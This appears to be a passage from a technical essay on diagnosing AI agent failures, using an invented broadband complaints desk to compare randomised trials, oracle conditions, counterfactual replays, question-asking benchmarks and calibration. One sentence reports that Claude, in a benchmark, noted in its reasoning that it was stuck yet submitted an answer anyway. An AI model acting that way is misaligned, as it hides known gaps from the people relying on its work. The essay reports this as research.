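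Ye and colleagues also assume that new users keep coming from the same population, which is harder to defend for a long trial. If the desk handled 2,000 such cases a week, the even split would take under six weeks and the 5% design about 29, plus 30 days to see the last outcomes. The share of flagged accounts could change during the trial. The average effect of a credit is 5 points minus a quarter of the percentage of accounts with a flag, so credits do harm on average only when that share is above 20%. If the trial correctly found an effect of −2.5 points and repairs then brought the share down to 10%, the true effect would become +2.5. The desk would therefore have to keep testing a small random share of cases, and compare credits and refusals from the same period.

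### Adding the old log to the new data

It is tempting to save cases by combining the trial with the existing log. Suppose the log has grown to 100,000 cases, including 34,000 refusals with a success rate of 48.2%. The 5% design adds 2,900 random refusals, which succeed 68.0% of the time. Together they give

(34,000 × 48.2% + 2,900 × 68.0%) ÷ 36,900 = 49.8%.

The new evidence is sound, but the log makes up 92% of the combined data, so nearly all of the log's bias remains. Pooling the credited cases in the same way gives 74.5%, so credits would still appear to help by about 25 percentage points.

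A better combination weights the log by how wrong it may be. For an average of the two sources, the weight on a very large log that minimises the expected squared error is

variance of the trial estimate ÷ (variance of the trial estimate + squared bias of the log).

The log should get a weight of 5% with 100 random refusals and 0.2% with 2,900. The company doesn't know the log's bias beforehand but can estimate it by comparing the log with the trial.

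Ye and colleagues' learning program chooses an action, then looks for a matching case in the log and learns from its outcome. It tries the action on a live user only when the log has no suitable case left. In one example, a company places adverts below videos or pictures. Pictures are better for everyone, but people who like videos click more and have mostly seen adverts below videos, so placing adverts below videos looks better in the log. With 10,000 new users, choosing by the raw log loses about 226 clicks compared with the best policy. An A/B test loses 60, and their method loses fewer than 6.

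This works because the log records who likes videos. The method assumes no hidden confounder. At the desk, it would give the agent thousands of biased refusals before the first live case.

### Replaying the agent's answers

In May 2026, Jin and Syrgkanis proposed a way to combine a log, a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns each candidate model on stored requests. They use the simulator to find out what a model would have written and the experiment to estimate how good that text is for users in general, two questions that a log mixes together.

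Suppose half of all readers like short summaries and rate them 0.9, while the rest rate them 0.5, so the true average is 0.7. If 90% of the people who choose a model that writes short summaries like them, its summaries average 0.86 in the log. This error remains even if the log contains the same summaries as the experiment, because the logged ratings come from people who chose that style. The experiment assigns summaries to readers at random, so the average is 0.7.

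In symbols, let *M* be the model's output and *r*(*x*, *m*) the average rating in the experiment for output *m* in context *x*. The value of model *a* in that context is then

E[*Y* | do(*A* = *a*), *X* = *x*] = average of *r*(*x*, *M*) over the outputs *M* that the simulator produces for model *a*.

The log doesn't appear in this formula. It can make the estimate of *r* more precise, for example by showing which features of a text tend to matter, but the formula would identify the effect without it. The proof relies on five assumptions:

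- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator reproduces what each model would really write, and the experiment includes outputs of the same kinds.
- A given output, context and type of user lead to the same ratings in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- The user's hidden characteristics don't affect the output except through the recorded context.
- The experiment's contexts come from the population that the company cares about.

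The fourth assumption fails in conversations with several turns. If the agent asks about the fault, a flagged customer may mention that an engineer is due. Her reply changes what the agent writes next, so the hidden flag has influenced the output. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore restrict their result to single responses.

They compared six ways of using the data once the experiment and simulator had identified the effect. On news summaries, the method with the best average rank across 48 settings mixed the log with the experiment, choosing the log's weight by how well the result predicted held-out experimental ratings. On software repairs, the ranking depended on the measure of quality. A method that used the log only to learn useful features was among the best when the measure mostly reflected a repair's size and focus, but methods that learned directly from logged outcomes did better when the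 measure gave more weight to whether the repair worked.

In both tests, the researchers created the log and the experiment by resampling stored outputs, so neither test shows how the approach performs in a live service. They recommend running a live randomised trial to confirm any decision to deploy a model.

A simulator would help little with the desk's choice between a credit and a refusal. It could show how the agent would word either reply, but the company would still need to assign replies at random to learn whether a customer with a faulty line would come back. The simulator could do more to reduce the number of real cases needed if the company were comparing twenty agents that all refused credits in slightly different words, because customers' reactions to one agent's reply would also be evidence about similar replies from the others.

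## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from poor behaviour

Suppose the agent at the invented broadband desk still gives everyone a credit, even though a trial there has shown that refusing every credit works better. The company could show the agent the account flag, delete its lessons or try another model. Which of these will help depends on whether the agent lacks information or uses the information it has poorly.

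### Two gaps that add up

The difference between the best result anyone could get with the staff's information and the result the agent gets has two parts:

- knowledge gap = best result with the staff's information − best result with the agent's information
- behaviour gap = best result with the agent's information − the agent's actual result

With the invented success rates, the sum is

71.5 − 65.5 = (71.5 − 68.0) + (68.0 − 65.5) = 3.5 + 2.5 points.

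The earlier success rates were 71.5% for crediting only unflagged accounts, 68.0% for refusing everyone and 65.5% for crediting everyone, as the agent does. If staff see everything the agent sees, neither gap between successive rates can be negative, because staff can ignore any extra information.

The staff's own results are the wrong benchmark because staff sometimes give credits on flagged accounts and refuse them on unflagged ones, which lowers their success rate to 70.55%. The agent is 5.05 points behind them, which is 0.95 points less than the sum of its two gaps because the staff have a behaviour gap of that size themselves.

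### Why the split is harder in practice

The desk has only two actions and known success rates, so its best rules are easy to find. A real agent can write any reply, and nobody knows the best result it could get with either set of information, so evaluators have to use a stand-in, such as the best agent tested so far. If the company had never tried refusing everyone, it might take 65.5% as the best possible result without the flag. It would then attribute all 6.0 points to missing knowledge and overlook a 2.5-point gain that needs no new information.

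A behaviour gap can also come from an earlier knowledge gap. The agent gives everyone a credit because it learned from a log that lacked the flag. The 2.5 points still count as a behaviour gap because the better rule uses only what the agent sees in each case. But a more careful model could reach the same false conclusion from that log, so replacing the model might not help.

### Flag shown or hidden, lessons kept or removed

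The company can learn more by testing the agent under four conditions. When the tester shows the flag, she should also explain that it means a line fault and that a credit removes the fault from the repair queue. The table gives success rates for four invented agents that have learned the same false lesson, "never refuse a credit".

| What the agent does | Flag hidden, lesson kept | Flag hidden, lesson removed | Flag shown, lesson kept | Flag shown, lesson removed |
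|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the flag if it can see it, and otherwise the lesson | 65.5% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Follows the lesson even when the flag contradicts it | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Follows the flag if it can see it, and otherwise gives credits by habit | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Gives credits whatever it sees | 65.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |

All four agents look the same in normal use, where the flag is hidden and the false lesson is in place. For an agent that gives the flag priority over the lesson, showing the flag adds 6.0 points, although the knowledge gap is only 3.5. The gain is larger than that gap because the flag also stops the lesson from doing harm.

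If the agent gives the lesson priority over the flag, showing the flag doesn't help until someone removes the lesson. A company that tested only the flag would wrongly conclude that the information was useless. If the agent gives credits by habit, removing the lesson makes no difference, but the flag still helps.

An agent that always gives credits, regardless of what it sees, has a behaviour gap of 2.5 points when the flag is hidden and 6.0 points when the flag is visible. The gap grows because the agent's results stay the same even though it now has the information to reach 71.5%.

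The company can run the agent on stored complaints under all four conditions and record only its decisions, so no customer gets worse treatment because of the test. The success rates still have to come from a randomised trial.

### One added fact

An *oracle condition* is a test run in which the evaluator supplies the missing information or a perfect component. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, used one to test a coding agent that built scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each scene needed a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A person saw only the finished picture and told the agent what was wrong. A run succeeded if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't collide with another object.

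Three groups of ten runs used increasingly detailed instructions, and no run succeeded. With the most detailed instructions, the agent alternated between two mistakes. When it treated the ground as an obstacle, every possible position for a tree or car counted as a collision, so the program ran out of time and left those objects out. After the person pointed out the missing objects, the agent changed the collision check, but the new check ignored the house and objects overlapped it. When told about the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground.

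A fourth group received one extra instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision check. In three separate tests, the agent then produced successful scenes within three rounds of runs and feedback. The agent had written its other functions competently, so Wang and Wang conclude that the main problem was the feedback, because a picture doesn't show which fault in the code produced it.

But the agent had written the code, so a better programmer might have found the mistake without help. Some of the loss could therefore come from a behaviour gap. The extra instruction can't settle this because it gave the agent the solution. Telling the agent only that placement had timed out would be a better test of missing information. The study also used only one evaluator and one family of models, and the three unsuccessful groups stopped after two rounds.

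### Perfect search and original conversations

Agents can also lose information that they once had. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, study agents that store what users tell them over many conversations. They ask the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| As deployed | What its own search finds in its own notes |
| Perfect search | Every relevant item in its own notes |
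| Original passages | The relevant parts of the original conversations |

The differences in accuracy suggest where the information was lost:

- search error = accuracy with perfect search − accuracy as deployed
- note-taking error = accuracy with the original passages − accuracy with perfect search
- use error = 100% − accuracy with the original passages

In one example, a user mentions that her budget app works with ZephyrBank and later says that Alex's finance app works with StarlingBank. When asked after 50 conversations which bank her own app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly with perfect search. The other three needed the original passages because their notes had lost the connection between ZephyrBank and the user's app. Better search would therefore have fixed only half of these identical mistakes.

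Supplying clean evidence can make an agent look better than it is. When given only the relevant passages, the agents answered at least 97% of the questions correctly. When the researchers mixed the same passages into what each agent had been reading, the systems that extract or rewrite information had error rates of 8% to 20% after 50 conversations, while the error rate of a system that stores conversations word for word stayed at 2%. Agents were also worse at using a remembered fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than at answering a direct question.

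Zhu and colleagues say that these measures indicate which stage probably needs repair but don't divide the causes exactly. The method also assumes that the answer appeared in a conversation. The researchers ensured this by planting the facts themselves, and a strong model given the full history answered 99% of the questions correctly. At the desk, no conversation mentions the flag, so even the original passages would leave it out, and the formula would count the resulting mistakes as poor use of information.

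### When the answer was available

Another approach is to sort mistakes by whether the agent had enough information to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. An evaluator can judge this without knowing the correct answer. The larger models of that time usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models made more mistakes even with sufficient context.

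Those models are now out of date, but the sorting method is still useful. However, it can miss a hidden variable. Suppose the desk's help page says that customers with three outages in a month qualify for a credit. The page and the customer's message seem to show whether the customer qualifies, so a judge who reads only what the agent read would call the context sufficient, while someone who knows about the flag would disagree.

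*CL-bench Life* (2026) tests newer models on 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and workout logs. People wrote the tasks and put everything needed to solve them into the context. To count as solved, a task's answer has to meet every item on a checklist averaging about 13 items. GPT-5.4, the best of ten models, solved 19.3% of the tasks. Without the context it solved 1.7%, so the tasks depend on the information supplied.

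The study distinguishes between *ignoring* context and *misusing* it. A model ignores context when a necessary fact doesn't affect its answer. It misuses context when it considers the fact but misinterprets it or fails to combine it with other facts. An agent at the desk ignores the customer's remark about an engineer if it gives a credit without considering the remark. It misuses the remark if it mistakes last Thursday's visit for a future appointment.

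Depending on the model, 76% to 84% of failures involved misuse and 35% to 45% involved ignored information, with some involving both. Repeating the facts more prominently might help with ignored information but would help less with misuse. The low overall scores partly reflect strict marking, since GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the checklist on about 77% of the tasks.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran their own experiments on a simulated network of 20 genes with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Each agent then named the fault and proposed a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly named the fault in only 55% of them. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the network, so a good outcome doesn't show that the agent understood the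 cause.

The researchers could simulate every permitted experiment, including those the agents never ran. The permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of 60 networks. In 43 networks, other faults also fitted the first observations, but an experiment could rule out at least one of them. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of sessions on those 43 networks, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one.

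To find out why, the researchers gave seven models the record of an earlier investigation with different amounts of help.

| Help given with the full record | Correct diagnoses, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes, and the result each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive experiment when they knew what results to expect from each cause. They had much more trouble working out those results themselves. The weakest model did hardly better at that stage than guessing between two causes, which would be right half the time.

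The desk's agent faces a similar problem when its success rate for credits falls from 82.0% to 65.5%. It can learn from the drop only if it works out that careful selection by staff would lead to such a drop, but a real benefit from credits would not.

An agent may also fail because the test is faulty. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) audited 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a test of tool use. Hu found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and mistakes by the agent in 35 of them. Because the audit covered only tasks with many failures, it doesn't show how common such problems are overall. Still, an agent that wrote a lesson after each failure could learn to change behaviour that was already right.

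### Running a case again with one thing changed

Companies often diagnose failures by having a language model read the transcript. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten categories, including "insufficient context", where the model's input lacks essential information, and "context miss", where the agent overlooks information it had. GPT-5.1, the best plain model tested, was correct only 18.15% of the time on the paper's diagnosis data. The paper's own method, which first turns the transcript into a structured graph, did better, with accuracies from 28% to 54% on a dataset the researchers built.

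A transcript can show that a fact was missing, but not whether the agent would have acted differently with it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore argue that a tester should save the state of a run partway through, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue. They would also accept a less demanding method if researchers had checked it against such runs. For the study, two language models coded 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state partway through and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

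Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to change the history:

- correct the errors in it;
- keep the text but attribute it to a different source;
- replace it with neutral or idealised text of the same length;
- insert an error, an outdated fact or a summary.

Researchers can test behaviour separately from knowledge by changing the apparent source of a claim while keeping its wording the same. In one experiment, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. The models had enough knowledge to spot the mistake but used it less when the claim appeared to be their own.

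The change also has to fit the rest of the case. Suppose the desk's agent has given a credit, and a tester edits the conversation so that the agent appears to have refused it. If the credit is still on the account, the conversation now contradicts the company's records, and the agent's next action may show only how it handles the contradiction. The tester could avoid this by restarting from a point before the credit was given.

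**Imperfect copies.** A restored copy of a saved state can also behave differently from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random. The five copies restored from each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed all the differences.

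The final score was the same in every case, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the problem. Because a fixed program made the choices, the test can't show whether such differences would change a language model's choices. The result is still a reason for testers to compare a restored run with the original before they change anything.

Even a carefully executed change may not identify the cause. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) planted a known error in one step of a multi-step search, let the agent finish, and tested whether different methods could find that step. In such a search, the agent might look up who founded a company and then search for that person's birthplace.

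The table shows the results for 51 failed runs with a false fact planted in the second step.

| Method | Found the right step |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the transcript | 49% |
| Repair one step, keep the others fixed and ask for an answer | 59% |
| Repair one step and let the agent redo everything after it | 14% |

The difference in results between reading the transcript and repairing a single step could easily be due to chance. All three methods also had the correct answer to the original question, which a company usually wouldn't have.

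Redoing the later steps may have worked poorly because it can also remove the planted error. The method tested the earliest steps first. If the error was in the second step, the method would start by repairing the first step, which was correct, and the agent would then redo the second step without the error. The answer could come out right, and the method would wrongly identify the first step as the cause.

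Paired runs can also show whether giving an agent information helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent doing household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation. At one point in each task, they replaced what the agent saw with its view from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two copies and gave one a fresh look at its surroundings.

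Across 106 tasks in which the agent's view was outdated, an immediate fresh look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The average gain was 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. When the agent's view had been correct all along, the fresh look turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. Because gains and losses offset each other in the average, an average gain from supplying information doesn't measure how many cases failed for lack of it.

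### Information or hint

An evaluator who supplies a fact also signals to the agent that the fact matters. An agent that sees a new line about the account flag might become more careful about credits even if it doesn't understand the flag. The evaluator could then mistake the effect of a warning for the effect of the information.

Xiao and colleagues measured something similar by separating the act of looking from what the agent saw. In 67 tasks where the agent's view was outdated, they waited four actions before intervening.

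| Intervention | Change in success |
|---|---|
| The agent looks again and sees the result | +13.4 points |
| The agent looks again, but the result stays hidden | +10.5 points |
| The agent reconsiders its plan without looking | +1.5 points |

As the middle row shows, hiding the up-to-date information reduced the net gain only from nine tasks to seven, so the 13.4 points don't measure the value of that information alone. The extra step may also have helped by interrupting a course of action that was going to fail. But when the agent's view was correct and the researchers stepped in at once, all three interventions lowered success.

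Several controls can show how much of a gain comes from the information:

- *An irrelevant fact of the same length.* Instead of the fault flag, the tester could show whether the customer gets paper bills.
- *The fact among its competitors.* Zhu and colleagues return the correct passages together with similar but wrong ones, such as both banks in the earlier example, and don't mark which is which. The agent still has to choose.
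- *Real facts attached to the wrong cases.* The tester could shuffle the flags among the accounts, so that 30% of customers appear to have a fault but the flag reveals nothing about them.

Suppose any extra note about an account makes the desk's agent refuse a credit. Adding an irrelevant note to every account would then raise success from 65.5% to 68.0%. Adding the true flag status instead would raise it to 71.5% if the agent used it correctly. Of that 6.0-point gain, 2.5 points would come from the presence of a note and 3.5 from the information in it. Without testing the irrelevant note, the company would attribute the whole gain to the flag.

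If the agent instead refuses only when it sees a fault flag, shuffling the flags would make it refuse a random 30% of customers. Its success rate would be 0.30 × 68.0% + 0.70 × 65.5% = 66.25%. The other 5.25 points of the gain would depend on each flag being on the right account. This test can also be run on stored complaints.

An irrelevant fact can also distract the agent. In the earlier maths experiments, models did worse after reading the solution to an unrelated problem than after reading no solution at all. Comparing the true fact only with a distracting one would exaggerate the true fact's value, so the test also needs runs with no fact added.

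### The same information for everyone

An evaluator can also compare people and machines after giving them the same information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors, describes an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI system's prediction. The AI system used only the X-ray, so the fair comparison of skill is with radiologists who lacked the history. Comparing radiologists with and without the history measures what the history adds.

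Patients' clinical histories improved the radiologists' assessments on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The problem was their behaviour, because they could have ignored the predictions and done no worse than without them, and using them well could have helped.

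The desk could do the same by having staff handle practice cases without the flag. Their best possible result would then be 68.0%, the same as the agent's. But staff have learned from earlier cases that some accounts have hidden faults, so they might refuse more often or ask about an engineer, even though they would see the same information as the agent in each case.

Gogleva and colleagues compared models in this way. When each model ran its own experiments on the 43 networks, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 9% to 58%. When all seven models read the same records, it ranged from 37% to 77%. Some models had therefore done badly partly because of the evidence they gathered, not only because they interpreted it poorly. Nearly all the shared records came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the result might differ with records from a less thorough investigator.

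**A test for undocumented expertise.** A company can sometimes check whether its experts use unrecorded information, even if it doesn't know what that information is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) describes a test that pairs cases with the same recorded facts and swaps the experts' predictions within each pair. If the experts know nothing beyond the records, the swapped predictions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The researchers applied the test to doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding, and found signs that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score.

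An analyst might treat each credit given at the desk as a prediction that the customer won't come back, and each refusal as a prediction that she will. By that measure, staff would be right in 7,175 of the 10,000 logged cases, or 71.8%. If all the complaints look alike and the analyst shuffles the decisions among them, the expected accuracy is 56.6%. The staff therefore appear to know something that the log doesn't contain.

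But desk B, where the flag is unrelated to faults, would produce exactly the same figures. Its staff don't know who will come back. Their decisions match the outcomes because the credits themselves raise success from 48.2% to 82.0%, which violates the test's assumption that a prediction doesn't change the outcome it predicts.

The trial described earlier, in which staff state their intention before a coin toss decides whether the customer gets the credit, would fix this. The analyst would compare only customers who received the same treatment.

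| | Success with a credit, staff meant to give one | Success with a credit, staff meant to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Desk A (the running example) | 82.0% | 33.4% |
| Desk B | 82.0% | 82.0% |

At desk A, but not at desk B, the staff's intentions help predict which customers will come back, even when everyone in the comparison gets a credit. The company could use this test before anyone had identified the flag to find out whether its staff had useful information that the agent lacked.

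## Tests of whether an agent notices what it cannot see

An agent that can't see the account flag can still handle a case well if it suspects something is missing. The table lists its options at the invented broadband desk and how often each would succeed.

| What the agent does | What this requires | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone a credit | Nothing | 68.0% |
| Hands every case to staff | Staff time for the whole case | 70.55% |
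| Asks staff about the account, then decides | A short, correct answer from staff | 71.5% |
| Looks up the flag | Access to the internal system | 71.5% |
| Promises a credit "if no repair is pending" | Someone to check before paying it | 71.5% |

Asking works better than handing over the case because staff don't always act on the flag, while this agent always acts on the answer. Asking brings 3.5 more successes per 100 cases than refusing everyone. All of these extra successes come from unflagged accounts, because the agent refuses flagged accounts either way.

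The agent could ask staff, "Is there any reason not to give this customer a credit?" without knowing that flags exist. But it has to notice that its records may be incomplete, ask for the right thing and use the reply, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### Noticing, asking and using the reply

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately on 500 programming tasks. Each task had a full description and a short one that left out important details. A second model, which could see the full description, played the user. To test noticing, the researchers gave agents one of the two descriptions at random and recorded whether they asked anything early on. The table shows the results when the researchers told agents in the prompt that asking questions was critical to success.

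| Model | Asked although nothing was missing | Didn't ask although something was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, so a test with only incomplete tasks would have ranked it first. These models are now old, but the test shows why evaluators need complete tasks too.

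In another part of the study, the agents had to ask for the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full description, and Llama solved 54% as many. Qwen 3 Coder obtained the most information, but it sometimes asked where the relevant files were and then searched for them anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks where it had received file locations and 55% of the others. The model chose when to ask, so it may have received file locations more often on harder tasks, which could explain the difference. But the repeated searches show that it made poor use of the replies.

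Later models have similar problems. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions don't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that target a missing fact.

When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing facts, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. These drops overstate how poorly the models asked questions, because missing a single fact is enough to fail a task, and Claude obtained 61% of the missing facts.

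Claude often noticed a gap only after it had started work. It obtained just 11% of the facts when it had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database. Exploring would help less at the desk, because the agent's lookup tool doesn't show that a field is missing.

An agent may notice that it lacks information and still not ask for it. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with rewards for useful questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks.

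### Facts that change the decision

*From Questions to Decisions* tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter, using 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records, while an operator holds the missing facts. The table gives an example of each of the five kinds mentioned earlier.

| Why the records lack the fact | Example |
|---|---|
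| Nobody wrote it down | The vans hold at most 60 crates |
| There was an accident | A truck broke down this morning |
| News arrived later | A hotel chain placed an order |
| The records don't reflect a recent update | A power-grid company changed its rules |
| Someone made a mistake | A worker's certificate has lapsed, but the records still list it |

The operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as a particular van, so the agent can't collect every fact by asking, "Are there any other constraints?" But at a real desk that may be the best question, because an agent that has never heard of account flags can't ask about them.

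A program scores each plan from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. It also calculates the value of each hidden fact. For any plan, it takes the larger of two losses, the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it doesn't. The fact's *regret* is the smallest such loss that any plan can achieve:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* without the fact, loss of *x* with the fact).

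At the desk, refusing a credit loses 5 percentage points if the account is unflagged, and giving one loses 20 points if it is flagged. Neither choice loses anything otherwise. Refusing is safer because its largest possible loss is smaller, so the flag's regret is 5 points. This is more than the 3.5 points that asking gains on average, because regret doesn't depend on how common flags are.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have a *twin*, a similar fact that leaves it unchanged. In one task, the first of two vehicles must return by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best route. An agent that asks about everything learns both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should ask mainly about the first vehicle.

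The benchmark scores the first plan the agent submits, before the operator accepts or rejects it. The last two columns show how many of the important facts and twins the agent had learned by then.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it must ask | Loss with all facts supplied | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
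| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from missing information, since all four models planned much better when they had every fact. When they had to ask for facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. In 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins, so it wasn't directing its extra questions at the important facts.

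Agents could revise their plans twice after a rejection. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, so the final plan is a poor measure of how much an agent asks. An agent at the desk wouldn't get a correction this quickly, because a repeat contact may come weeks later and doesn't show which fact was missing.

### Compensation before questions

In complaint handling, the customer often has the missing information. Ng and colleagues built their 2,500 simulated complaints from public exchanges between customers and companies, covering airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The agent's replies affect what the simulated customer reveals next, and the conversation ends when the customer accepts a solution or gives up.

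GPT-5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5 for how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how suitable the outcome was. The table shows results averaged over the five industries for the three models whose first offers the researchers timed.

| Model | Quality score | Customers who accepted | First offer made in opening reply | Details known at first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
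| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 89% | 31% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 89% | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 57% | 63% | 21% |

Customers accepted solutions from DeepSeek and Qwen equally often, but Qwen usually made its first offer sooner and offered about 40% more compensation. An evaluator who looked only at acceptance would miss these differences.

The agents' behaviour was part of the problem. Giving them a standard procedure raised the quality score of all four models tested, even though the procedure contained no new information about the customer. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, rose from 2.98 to 3.40. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on better conversations raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58 and nearly halved the compensation it offered.

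GPT-5 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, although the researchers compared the scores it gave with those given by three other models and by people. They didn't test human staff on the same complaints. The simulation also leaves out companies' full internal systems, so it can't show whether an agent would ask staff about something the customer doesn't know.

### Likely facts treated as certain

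When an agent cannot see something, it may also assume whatever is usually true. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 puzzles in which an agent looks for a coin in a nine-room building. The agent doesn't know how the rooms connect, but it may receive statistics, such as how often one room lies west of another (83% of the time, for example).

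Some agents planned only with connections they had observed, while others guessed the unknown connections and planned the whole route. The two kinds found the coin about equally often. With the statistics, the agents that guessed needed about 40% fewer calls to the model but made more failed moves.

The guessing agents stated many of the likely connections as facts when they wrote a formal description of the building for a planning program. The experiment's design encouraged this, because the researchers had told these agents to assume a value for every unknown, and the formal language had no simple way to mark a connection as probable. The statistics were exactly right for the set of puzzles, so the experiment didn't measure the harm that wrong statistics would do.

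An agent can learn correct statistics and still make the wrong choice. If the desk's agent learned that 70% of accounts have no flag and treated every account as unflagged, it would give everyone a credit. That is worse than refusing everyone, because a wrong credit does four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The agent should give a credit only if it is more than 80% sure that the account has no flag.

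### Learning to predict failure

If an agent could tell when it was likely to fail, it could hand those cases over. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. In the main experiment, it did simulated household tasks and made six attempts at each during training. The main part of the reward for its confidence was

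1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is its stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.

*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often the prediction comes true. Attempts given a 60% chance of success should succeed 60% of the time. Hathidara sorted the forecasts into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size. The average gap fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

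Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant estimate of 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error, but it couldn't have helped anyone decide which tasks to hand over.

After training, the model's confidence was a better predictor of success. About 20% of all attempts succeeded. Among the tenth of early steps where the model was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. This gain came from recognising which tasks it would fail. The model became no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, although it showed some improvement in the first few steps of a second set of text games.

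### Calibrated and wrong for every account

The desk's agent can't tell its customers apart because they all describe the same problem. If it gives everyone a credit and trains its forecasts on the outcomes, it will learn to predict 65.5% for every case.

| Account | Share of accounts | Forecast | Actual success | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 70% | 65.5% | 85% | 19.5 points too low |
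| Flagged | 30% | 65.5% | 20% | 45.5 points too high |
| All | 100% | 65.5% | 65.5% | none |

The forecast is perfectly calibrated because the errors cancel: 70% × 19.5 = 30% × 45.5. More training on outcomes won't change it. If *p* is the chance of success given everything the agent sees, the expected squared error of a forecast *c* is

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. Here *p* is 65.5%, and the expected error is 0.226. With the flag, the agent could forecast 85% or 20%, and the error would fall to 0.137. Both sets of forecasts have a calibration error of zero, so calibration alone doesn't show that information is missing.

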